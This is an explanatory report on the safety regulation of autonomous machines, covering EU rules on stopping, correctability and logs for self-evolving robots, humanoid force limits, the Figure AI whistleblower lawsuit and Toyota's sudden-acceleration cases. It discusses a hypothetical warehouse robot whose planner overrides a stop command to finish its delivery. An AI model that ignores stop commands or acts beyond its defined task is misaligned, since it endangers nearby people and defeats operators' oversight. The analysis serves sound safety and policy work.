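Participants at the meeting called for the Commission to investigate the root cause of each accident, including whether the machine was at fault, and national governments agreed. Some participants also argued that if the Commission adds categories to Annex I, it should consider removing existing ones. The Regulation required the Commission to report to Parliament and the Council on the data and the list by 20 July 2026. As of April, the Commission planned to present the accident analysis at the expert group's next meeting, tentatively on 22 October.

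### Humanoid robots as a worked example

The following assessment is the author's own illustration of Article 6 and has no official standing. It covers humanoid robots that work near people without a fence.

| Criterion | What is reasonably clear | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the hazard | A heavy machine with powered limbs can strike, crush or fall on someone | How often the controller chooses an unsafe movement |
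| Severity and reversibility | A fall or a fast arm could cause fractures, head injuries or death | How well limits on speed and force work in practice |
| Number of people affected | Usually one or two in each accident | Whether an update could give thousands of robots the same flaw |
| Frequency and duration of exposure | Potentially whole shifts within reach of the robot | How companies will deploy the robots once they are common |
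| Avoiding or limiting harm | Distance, speed limits and stop controls help | Whether bystanders can react in time, and whether a robot that loses power will fall on them |
| Failure of a safety component | A person detector that fails could leave someone unprotected | How often learned detectors fail outside their test conditions |

The evidence under Article 6(5) is much weaker than the case for severity. The official data end in 2023, videos rarely establish a cause, and manufacturers hold most records of near misses. Even a record with no injuries, like that of the imaginary fleet, would be consistent with a wide range of injury rates.

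A manufacturer could object that ordinary industrial robot arms have killed people and are not in Annex I, so the possibility of a fatal injury is not enough to justify listing humanoids. This is a good objection, and the Commission would have to show how humanoids differ, for example because they work without a fence, need power to stay upright, or have a controller that responds in unexpected ways. It could do this with impact measurements and repeated trials of the stop function, without waiting for a death.

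If such tests supported a finding of serious risk, choosing Part A over Part B would be fairly easy, because either a lack of suitable standards or the uncertainty in methods for assessing learned controllers would be enough. That finding seems plausible but is not yet well supported by the public evidence considered here. The Commission could also define a narrower category, such as humanoids that work without fences, to exclude small educational robots.

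### Stopping, staying within bounds and accepting correction

The safety requirements are in Annex III, and they apply whether or not a notified body takes part. For all machinery, manufacturers must design the control system so that hardware faults, errors in its logic, foreseeable human errors and foreseeable attacks do not create a hazardous situation. A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous movement just by blaming a software bug or a worker who pressed the wrong button.

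Under the Regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and the stop control must have priority over the start controls. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation. In the warehouse example, if the radio link had dropped the stop command, the design would probably breach the rule on wireless control. If the planner had received the command but given priority to the delivery, the design would probably breach the rule on stopping. In either case, an authority could order a correction without first proving that the planner had overridden the command.

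A machine can, however, move after a stop command without breaching the Regulation. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid might need to lower itself to the floor, because cutting its power could make it fall on someone. The Regulation also permits an operational stop that leaves the motors powered, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An investigator would have to determine whether the movement was part of a safe stop or a continuation of the task.

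Additional rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. This rule works well for a robot arm that sorts parcels inside a marked area. It provides much less protection if a manufacturer defines the task as "household assistance" and the space as the whole home. It may not help in a warehouse either, because a robot that ignores "stop" and keeps carrying shelves along its usual route may still be within its defined task and space.

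It must also be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe. For machinery in general, the control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution. The wording gives less guidance on behaviour the manufacturer neither intended nor foresaw, although the general duty to prevent hazardous situations still applies. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to operators, in a form they understand, what it is going to do and why.

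Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless site vehicles, must have a supervisory function where relevant. It lets a person at a distance receive information and warnings from the machine, stop or restart it, and move it to a safe position. Unlike remote control, it does not involve steering the machine continuously. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. The function helps only if the warning reaches someone in time to respond, and it may not if an arm is already moving towards a person nearby.

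Under Annex III, a manufacturer that cannot meet an objective with current technology must still come as close to it as possible. A company could invoke this rule by arguing that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learned controller. The argument would be weak when the objective is to stop the robot, since a separate circuit can stop many robots whatever the controller does. It would be stronger for a humanoid that needs some control to avoid falling.

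### Records that only authorities can request

The Machinery Regulation requires robots to keep some of the evidence that an accident investigator would want. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of interventions in that software, legitimate or not. A log of interventions and of uploaded safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These records would help show whether someone had altered the warehouse robot, or whether three unexplained strikes had followed the same update.

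For self-evolving machines, manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for one year. If a learned detector failed to recognise a person, the record might show what it had detected and why it had not stopped the robot. But the duty covers only safety systems. If the robot's ordinary planner did not act on a stop command that never went through a safety system, the required record might omit that decision.

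Both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies, after the authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them, so the worker would have to rely on other law, such as the disclosure rules for product liability claims. The limit protects trade secrets and information about other workers, but the injured person may depend on an authority to act before the year is over.

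The one-year period is short compared with the reporting schedule. If a robot injured someone in March 2027, the manufacturer could delete the decision data in March 2028, but the national government might not include the accident in its statistics until July 2030. Anyone who then noticed a pattern in the statistics could not check it against the original records unless an authority had requested them earlier.

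Authorities can also request source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, a definition that does not fit the millions of numbers in a trained neural network well. Authorities might still obtain the numbers under their broader power to request all information necessary to demonstrate conformity, but a manufacturer could dispute whether the numbers were necessary.

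### What "self-evolving" covers

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers all learned behaviour or only the behaviour of machines that keep learning after sale. For example, engineers might train a camera system to recognise people near a robot arm and then freeze its network. The system's response still depends on training, but it learns nothing new at work, so the term would cover it only on the broader reading.

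The testing company Intertek (2025) supports the broad interpretation. It notes that most machine learning models have fixed parameters once in use, and that only a small subset continue to learn. In its view, a system trained before sale still counts as self-evolving if it can adapt its behaviour based on that training. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* also includes fixed models that developers have trained to respond flexibly to new inputs. Testing companies would gain work from this interpretation, which is a reason for caution but does not make it wrong.

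One argument for the broad interpretation is that a frozen network can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. Another is that the narrow interpretation would leave the two machine learning categories in Part A almost empty. According to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies suggested that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. If only a small fraction of those keep learning, lawmakers would have created the categories for very few products.

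The wording favours the narrow interpretation. Annex I requires both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats them as separate properties. If every learned system were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing. Annex III also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and its "intended evolution", which suggests change over time. The distinction also matters for testing, because a notified body can test the exact version of a frozen network that customers will use, whereas a network that keeps learning may differ from the tested version within a week.

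Under the narrow interpretation, the camera system might not need outside assessment if the manufacturer built it into a robot that Annex I does not list. If the manufacturer sold the camera separately as a person detector, it would still fall into Part B, and a notified body would have to assess it unless suitable standards covered all the relevant requirements. The Commission told the expert group in 2025 that delays in producing standards would not create an exemption.

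The dispute also affects the evidence available after an accident. The same expression, with the words "or logic" added in Annex III, determines whether a machine must stay within a defined task and movement space, be correctable at all times and record its safety decisions. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, most learned robots might be exempt from all three requirements. The rules on stopping would still apply, but an investigator might have no record of what the safety system decided.

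The broad interpretation fits the Regulation's purpose better, while the narrow one fits its language better. An official guide to the Regulation was still in preparation in April 2026, with AI as one of its priorities, but the European Commission confirmed to the expert group that the guide will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and a suitable case may take years to reach it. Until then, a cautious manufacturer can involve a notified body, but a less cautious competitor may skip that step to save money.

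Customers can also change a robot's behaviour by retraining it or installing different software. If a business makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard that requires additional guards or protective devices, the business takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This rule does not apply to people who modify their own robots for private, non-professional use. It also does not clearly cover a robot that develops new behaviour through the learning its manufacturer intended, since no outside person has modified it.

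### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Learned safety systems in machines were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that requires third-party assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the example of an autonomous anti-collision device that would have fallen under both laws.

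The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

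The machinery change was an amendment made at short notice that long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. Parliament adopted the whole package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The vote covered many other subjects, so it does not measure support for the machinery provision alone.

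The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change, according to an article in Social Europe. The article describes a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a colleague of the driver and does not brake. The driver has to stop the vehicle, and there is no record to explain the failure. ETUC argues that the change removed clear legal protections and left workers waiting up to two years for replacements that may be weaker. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until new machinery standards are available, but ETUC points out that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not supply a missing one.

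Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, according to the same article. The industry argues that manufacturers should not have to prove the safety of one device under two overlapping laws. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need one assessment for the safety component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. It says the lawmakers' stated aim is to reorganise the requirements, not remove them. ETUC replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus's preamble supports this point, as it describes provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing safety and quality procedures.

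ETUC's complaint about a two-year gap is less convincing. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI systems in products until 2 August 2028, so they would not have protected forklift drivers before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will still require safe control systems and, for self-evolving safety functions, third-party assessment. ETUC's concern about what happens after August 2028 is better founded. If the Commission finishes late, the AI Act's requirements will not automatically apply in the meantime. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but they cannot rewrite it.

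ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as the forklift's automatic brakes. The Omnibus changed the definition in the AI Act so that a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An automatic brake meant to prevent collisions would fit this definition. A component can also qualify if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. Software that a manufacturer presents as driver assistance or performance optimisation is more likely to be excluded, even though people may come to rely on it for safety.

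The requirement to report serious incidents could improve the evidence most. At present, manufacturers must inform authorities if they have reason to believe that a machine fails to comply and presents a risk. A manufacturer that blames an accident on the worker may conclude that it has nothing to report. A separate duty to report serious incidents would give authorities a chance to request the safety records before the year runs out. However, the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI systems. The ordinary learned controller of a humanoid robot will probably not count as one as long as Annex I does not list such robots.

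## Humanoid robots: draft safety standards and the Figure AI lawsuit

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect people from moving machines, but engineers mostly rely on technical standards for specific limits, such as how hard a robot may press on someone's chest and how often its stop function may fail. Engineers have had such limits for factory robot arms for years. The standards for walking humanoids are still drafts, and the best-known claim about how hard a humanoid can hit comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI by a safety engineer the company had fired.

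### How hard a robot may press or strike

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that sets force and pressure limits for robots that touch people. The pressure limits come from experiments in which researchers pressed a probe against volunteers until it began to hurt, which happens well below the level at which bones break. The limits differ by body part. Force is measured in newtons (N), and 10 N is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

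| Body part | Force limit, sustained pressing | Force limit, brief impact | Pressure limit, sustained pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher limit | 130 N/cm² at mid-forehead |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² at the breastbone |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 250 N/cm² on muscle |

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. A 100 N push on the forehead is below the force limit, and a padded surface that spreads it over 2 cm² keeps the pressure to a tolerable 50 N/cm². The same push through a 0.5 cm² screw head produces 200 N/cm², which is too high.

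Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit with the specification's simple collision model, which treats the body part as a spring. The peak force, F = v√(μk), is proportional to *v*, the speed at which the robot and the person meet. It also depends on *k*, the stiffness of the body part, and *μ*, which combines the two moving masses. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, *μ* is (10 × 40)/(10 + 40) = 8 kg. The 280 N limit then allows a speed of 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second, which is roughly half walking pace.

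Force limiting also depends on how well the robot measures contact. Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the Chinese manufacturer Agibot, has called the lack of standardised touch sensors a bottleneck for the industry.

### How often a safety function may fail

Limits on force and speed protect people only while the function that enforces them is working. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions from performance level *a* to level *e* by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. That probability must be below one in a million at level *d*, a common requirement for industrial robots, and below one in ten million at level *e*.

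A fleet of 1,000 humanoids, each working 4,000 hours a year, would work 4 million hours a year in total. Across the fleet, a stop function at the upper limit of level *d* would have about four dangerous failures a year, and one at the upper limit of level *e* about 0.4. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from working if someone needed it. Someone gets hurt only if the need arises before anyone notices the failure.

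Engineers calculate these probabilities from the known failure rates of parts such as relays and sensors, and how well the system detects its own faults. The method does not suit neural networks, which can run exactly as trained and still fail to recognise a crouching worker. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2025), a German research institute, nobody can yet show that AI-generated movements meet the safety standards for robots. The institute was promoting its own alternative, a system that projects a visible warning zone around a robot and detects anyone who enters it, but the difficulty is real. Showing through testing alone that a learned function fails less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure, by the rule of three. The fleet of 1,000 would need nine months, and the manufacturer might have to start again after a software update.

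Manufacturers therefore usually let a learned controller choose the movements and use a separate, simpler system to limit speed or cut the power. But cutting the power to a humanoid is itself dangerous.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Pressing the emergency stop on an arm bolted to the floor cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If it loses power while leaning by five degrees, it will reach the floor in a little over a second. If a rigid rod 1.7 metres long tips over from vertical, its upper end hits the ground at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second, roughly eleven times the limit in the chest example. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land less hard. Fraunhofer IPA (2025), another German institute, also counts wheeled robots with a human-like upper body and two arms as humanoids,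 and a wheeled base that stands by itself avoids most of this problem.

Under existing standards, an emergency stop must either cut power to the machine's motors immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. A humanoid could make a controlled stop by stopping its arms, lowering itself to the floor and then switching off. Standing still with the motors on would avoid a fall, but it would leave a powered machine next to someone who may have pressed the button because the machine was moving unexpectedly.

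ISO 25785-1 is the most important draft standard for walking robots in factories. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, including two-legged ones, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a guide written for Robot Magazine. These robots can fall if their control stops, so some form of controlled stop is the obvious replacement for an immediate power cut. But ISO has not published the final standard, and has yet to confirm which stop it will require.

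A controlled stop leaves some autonomy risk because it relies on the robot's software. A humanoid that must kneel before it switches off needs its balance controller to work for another second or two after someone presses the button, even if that controller is what went wrong. The warehouse robot could have had an emergency stop that bypassed its software.

Designers can reduce this dependence by cutting power to the arms at once while the legs keep balancing, using a small separate controller to lower the robot, or adding a timer that removes all power if the robot has not reached the floor within a few seconds. They can also keep people further away. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the half second a fixed arm takes to stop, but 4.8 metres in the three seconds a humanoid takes to kneel. The clear area would also have to allow for the robot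 falling over.

### ISO standards still in preparation

When Le Fil Robotique summarised the guide on 21 September 2026, ISO had not published any of the five texts the guide examined. ISO 25785-1 had no announced publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was at the final approval stage, so it could be the first to appear. Texts on legged movement and on data for humanoid robots were also in preparation.

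Manufacturers can still use older standards for industrial arms and for robots that assist people, but these do not fully cover a machine that can fall over. The same humanoid may also come under one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot, so a buyer has to decide where the robot will work and who will be near it before asking whether it complies.

The Machinery Regulation will apply on schedule even without the standards, so manufacturers will have to justify their own solutions, and buyers will find it harder to compare companies' safety claims. But waiting also has advantages, because if ISO fixed a stopping method before engineers had tested the alternatives, every manufacturer might copy a poor one.

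### China's framework and nine proposed standards

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a national framework for humanoid standards in late February 2026. It has six parts, and the one on safety and ethics addresses loss of control most directly, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). This part calls for emergency stops and force limiting. A robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation should go into a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. It also gives guidelines on when a robot may decide for itself and when a person must intervene.

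These provisions address the right problems but leave the hardest design question open, because a two-legged robot needs power and a working balance controller to freeze without falling. A framework of this kind mainly sets out what standards should cover, so the article probably overstates it by calling it a baseline that every manufacturer must meet. Nine months later, the ministry was still proposing to write mandatory standards on the same subjects.

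On 2 December 2026, the ministry announced that it would seek comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by 周 and 张 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. One standard would cover the ethical design of humanoids, and the other eight would cover areas including mechanical and electrical safety. These are proposals to draft standards, so the technical requirements are still unwritten and manufacturers do not have to comply with them yet.

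Judging by its title, the mechanical safety standard is the most likely to deal with loss of control, because crushing, impacts and falls are mechanical hazards. The electrical standard could matter if it covers the power supply or the circuits that stop the robot. Most of the ethics standard concerns other subjects, such as protecting personal data, limiting emotional companionship and requiring users to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. But it would also cover accountability and give each robot a unique identifier that nobody can alter, which would help investigators match an event log to the right machine.

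Many humanoid robots will be built before the standards are final. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and was expected to make over 100,000 in the full year, according to an official cited by Global Times (2026).

Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, has asked US policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique. Engineers who build walking robots know more than most officials about how the robots fall, but they also benefit from rules that their own products already meet. Mandatory standards do not remove this conflict of interest. The Chinese committee behind the framework includes the heads of research institutes and robot companies, and its deputy directors include founders of Agibot and Unitree, two large humanoid manufacturers.

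China also has a grading standard, published in May 2025 by a humanoid research centre in Beijing, that rates robots on five levels from basic programmed actions to full autonomy. Robotics & Automation News proposes adding a separate rating for how much harm a robot could do. A slow household robot weighing 10 kg and an industrial one that can lift 50 kg and run at 15 km/h might both be fully autonomous, but a wrong movement by the industrial robot could do far more damage. The proposal has no official standing, but separating autonomy from potential harm helps in understanding the lawsuit against Figure AI.

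### The allegations in *Gruendel v. Figure AI*

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that develops humanoid robots for factories and homes. He sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots. His claims are allegations until a court finds them proved or Figure admits them.

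Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot in July 2025. According to the complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated that these forces were more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult skull.

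These ratios are hard to check without the measurements in newtons. If the pain threshold was the 130 N limit for the skull, the robot produced 2,600 N, and Gruendel must have assumed that a skull breaks at less than 1,300 N. If he used the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the chest, the figures rise to 5,600 N and 2,800 N. The force that breaks a skull depends heavily on where the blow lands and on the size and hardness of the striking surface. An independent expert would therefore need to know what the robot hit, which part of the robot made contact, how Gruendel calibrated the sensor and which fracture figure he used.

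The complaint also alleges that a robot "malfunctioned" and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door. The gash may be better evidence of high pressure than of high force, since a hard knuckle can pierce a thin sheet that a flat palm would only dent. On another occasion, according to Kalil (2025) in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

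Gruendel also says that when he joined in October 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reports or risk assessments for its robots. He wrote a safety plan that helped persuade investors to fund the company, but the plan was "gutted" the month the funding round closed, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*. Gruendel reportedly warned that the change could look fraudulent. He alleges that Figure abandoned a project to certify its emergency stop, and that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance" (quoted by Landymore in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*).

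Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his "falsehoods" in court. Figure had also announced plans for a centre for humanoid safety, according to Heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. The announcement shows a public commitment to safety but does not address Gruendel's specific claims. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case soon after it began. The current status of the case is unconfirmed, including whether Figure has since responded, filed a counterclaim or settled.

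Nearly all the press coverage repeats the same complaint, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. Some details also changed in the retelling. Robotics & Automation News (2025), citing Futurism, gave the depth of the gash as three-quarters of an inch, but Landymore's Futurism article says a quarter of an inch. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards also lists the lawsuit, in an entry with an AI-generated summary (*Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, 2025). Anyone using such a database to count robot incidents would need to exclude the unverified ones.

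### What a whistleblower has to prove

Gruendel bases his case on two sections of the California Labor Code and a court-made rule, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an analysis by the French law firm DDG. None of the three claims requires him to prove that the robot is dangerous.

Section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Gruendel must show that he had reasonable grounds for this belief and that, more likely than not, his warnings contributed to his dismissal, even if they weren't the only reason. Figure would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

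Section 98.6 forbids employers from punishing employees for internal complaints about working conditions. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, so the presumption would apply to any protected complaint he made from 4 June onwards. The warnings he says he gave after the July tests fall within that period.

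The courts' rule bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that violates an important public policy, such as workplace safety. Gruendel would have to show that such a reason was a substantial motive for his dismissal, which is harder than showing that his warnings contributed to it.

The timing helps Gruendel. He says that he received a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the impact tests, along with praise for his "continued growth and impact", and lost his job within weeks. He also says that Figure attributed the firing to a "change in business direction", but its spokesperson later cited poor performance. His lawyers could argue that the changed explanation suggests a pretext. However, both explanations could be true, and Figure may have records of problems that arose after the raise. Figure could also cite a LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised its "safety-forward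 approach", but he was writing about the battery, so the post is weak evidence against his claims about impact forces.

The case could therefore end without any finding about the robot. A jury might decide that Gruendel's fears were reasonable and that Figure retaliated, even if later tests showed he had overestimated the forces. It might also accept that the robot was dangerous but find that Figure would have fired him anyway. Or the parties could settle before trial, as most American civil litigants do.

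The lawsuit could still reveal useful evidence. Gruendel will want the impact measurements, his messages to executives and the near-miss records to show that his belief was reasonable. Court rules allow him to demand relevant documents from Figure, but the company can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, so regulators and the public may not see the documents even if his lawyers do.

### Strength and disobedience

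In the impact tests, the robot presumably did what the testers had told it to do. The results could show that it is strong and fast enough to injure someone severely, and so how bad an accident could be. They are not evidence that the robot would strike anyone against instructions, or of how often it would. An industrial press can crush a hand far more easily than a humanoid can, but its force is not evidence that it would disobey its operator.

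The refrigerator incident comes closer to autonomy risk, because the robot allegedly made a dangerous movement that nobody nearby expected. The word "malfunctioned" suggests a fault, but the complaint may use it loosely for any unwanted movement. A developer could have sent the wrong command, or someone could have been steering the robot remotely. The robot's learned controller could also have produced the punch while running as designed. Figure's control system, Helix, learns from demonstrations and adapts to situations it wasn't programmed for, so the last explanation is possible, but nothing in the quoted allegations supports it over the others.

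| Allegation | What it would show if true | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forces twenty times the pain threshold | The robot can injure someone severely | How often it strikes people in ordinary use |
| Punch to the refrigerator | A robot moved dangerously close to a worker | Whether a fault, human error, interference or the controller's own decision caused it |
| Kick near someone's head | People stood within reach of a moving robot | Whether someone had commanded the kick |
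| Abandoned emergency-stop certification | Figure lacked independent proof that the stop was reliable | Whether the stop worked |
| Weakened safety plan | Managers accepted less protection than they had shown investors | Whether the change made an accident more likely |

A robot's strength matters to a regulator even if the robot has shown no sign of disobedience. If it could fracture a skull, a dangerous movement that occurs once in a million hours is a serious concern, whatever the cause. Effective limits on force and speed protect workers without anyone having to establish why the robot moved. They would also make a robot's decision to act against its operator less harmful, which is one reason standards concentrate on them.

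To find out why the robot punched the refrigerator, an investigator would need the same kinds of records as in the warehouse example, and Figure would hold them. But Gruendel alleges that the company had no system for tracking near misses, so it may never have saved those records.

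## Toyota cars that drivers said accelerated on their own

Drivers complained that cars had acted against them long before anyone said the same of a humanoid robot. Between January 2000 and March 2010, US regulators received about 3,000 complaints from Toyota owners about cars that had accelerated unexpectedly. Many of the drivers said that the brakes had not worked either. NASA engineers read the software and took the parts apart. A jury later heard from experts who had also studied the software and reached a different conclusion from NASA's. The Toyota complaints led to more evidence than any of the robot accidents described earlier.

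### The Audi 5000

By early 1982, 107 owners of the Audi 5000, a German luxury saloon, had complained to the company about sudden acceleration accidents, according to the advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor (1987). Audi said it could find nothing wrong with the cars. It suggested that a floor mat might be trapping the accelerator and carried out the first of five recalls.

In 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a damning report that showed an Audi moving by itself. According to Curbside Classic (2007), a car blog that sides firmly with Audi, viewers did not see that an expert had connected a canister of compressed air to the transmission through a drilled hole. If that account is right, the film of this altered car was not evidence about the cars in the complaints.

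NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, commissioned a study of ten models, including two versions of the Audi 5000. In the resulting report, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) reasoned largely by elimination. An engine cannot produce high power unless its throttle opens wide. A mechanical fault that held the throttle open would leave evidence, and the brakes would have to fail at the same moment and then recover. Only a handful of the thousands of cars showed any sign of brake failure. They therefore concluded that the most probable explanation for most incidents was pedal misapplication, in which the driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, or both together.

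The study did not fully clear the cars. A fault in the idle-speed electronics of some Audi 5000s could push the car forward at up to 0.3 g for less than two seconds, enough to move it about 6 metres and startle the driver into pressing the wrong pedal. In the models with the most complaints, the pedals were also close together or felt alike. Cars with a lock that kept them in "Park" until the driver pressed the brake had lower complaint rates than similar cars without one. This supports the explanation that drivers pressed the wrong pedal, because the lock changes where drivers put their feet but would not repair a faulty throttle.

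Pollard and Sussman also assumed that tests should be able to reproduce an intermittent electronic fault, even one that left no physical trace. Critics have attacked the study ever since, and Belt still argues in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (2025) that its conclusion about the Audi was wrong. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told KPBS's *Runaway Cars* (2010) that regulators had mostly dismissed later complaints because they assumed the drivers had panicked.

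### Floor mats, sticking pedals and a wave of complaints

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350, made by Toyota, crashed at very high speed near San Diego, killing four people. A dealer had lent the car to Mark Saylor, an off-duty highway patrol officer. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that investigators found the accelerator melted onto a floor mat made for a different model. Three days before the crash, another customer had complained that the mat in the same car had trapped the pedal.

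Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles in October 2009 because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and added 1.1 million in January 2010. That month it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, some of them for the second time, because the pedal could stick. There was good evidence for both of these mechanical defects. But many drivers described a different problem, saying their cars had surged in car parks while they were pressing the brake. People suspected the electronic throttle, which Toyota had introduced in the Camry in 2002 to replace the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine.

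The number of complaints could not show whether the cars had accelerated on their own. Of the unintended acceleration complaints about Toyotas, 71% arrived after the October recall, including 43% in February and March 2010, when Congress was holding hearings. By the end of 2010 NHTSA had received complaints about 75 fatal incidents and 93 deaths, but 22 of those incidents involved cars without an electronic throttle. NHTSA traced only two fatal crashes to the vehicle, the one in San Diego and another that nobody had reported in a complaint.

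Event data recorders, which can store pedal use and speed in the seconds before a crash, provided better evidence. NHTSA received its first device for reading Toyota's recorders in March 2010 and inspected 58 crashed cars over the next few months. Six cars had no usable data, and 12 of the crashes did not involve unintended acceleration. NHTSA attributed one of the remaining 40 crashes to a floor mat and 39 to pedal misapplication. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking.

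The regulator believed that floor mats, not pedal errors, had caused the few long, high-speed incidents that were the most dangerous. But drivers do press the wrong pedal, so pedal error is more than a convenient excuse for manufacturers. *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles* (Tomerlin and Vernoy, 1990) reports 26 pedal errors among drivers in stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration.

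### What NASA tested and found

In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could cause the acceleration drivers had described. In this system, two sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, the engine computer reads them, and a motor opens the throttle to let air into the engine. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes how the team looked for ways the system could open the throttle without recording a fault code.

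The engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry. Toyota gave them its drawings and more than 280,000 lines of source code. Source code can reveal a dangerous sequence of events that road tests might not trigger. The team searched the code with automated tools, built models of the throttle logic and checked the models against a working pedal, computer and throttle on a bench. They also exposed six cars from the complaints to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some of the engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

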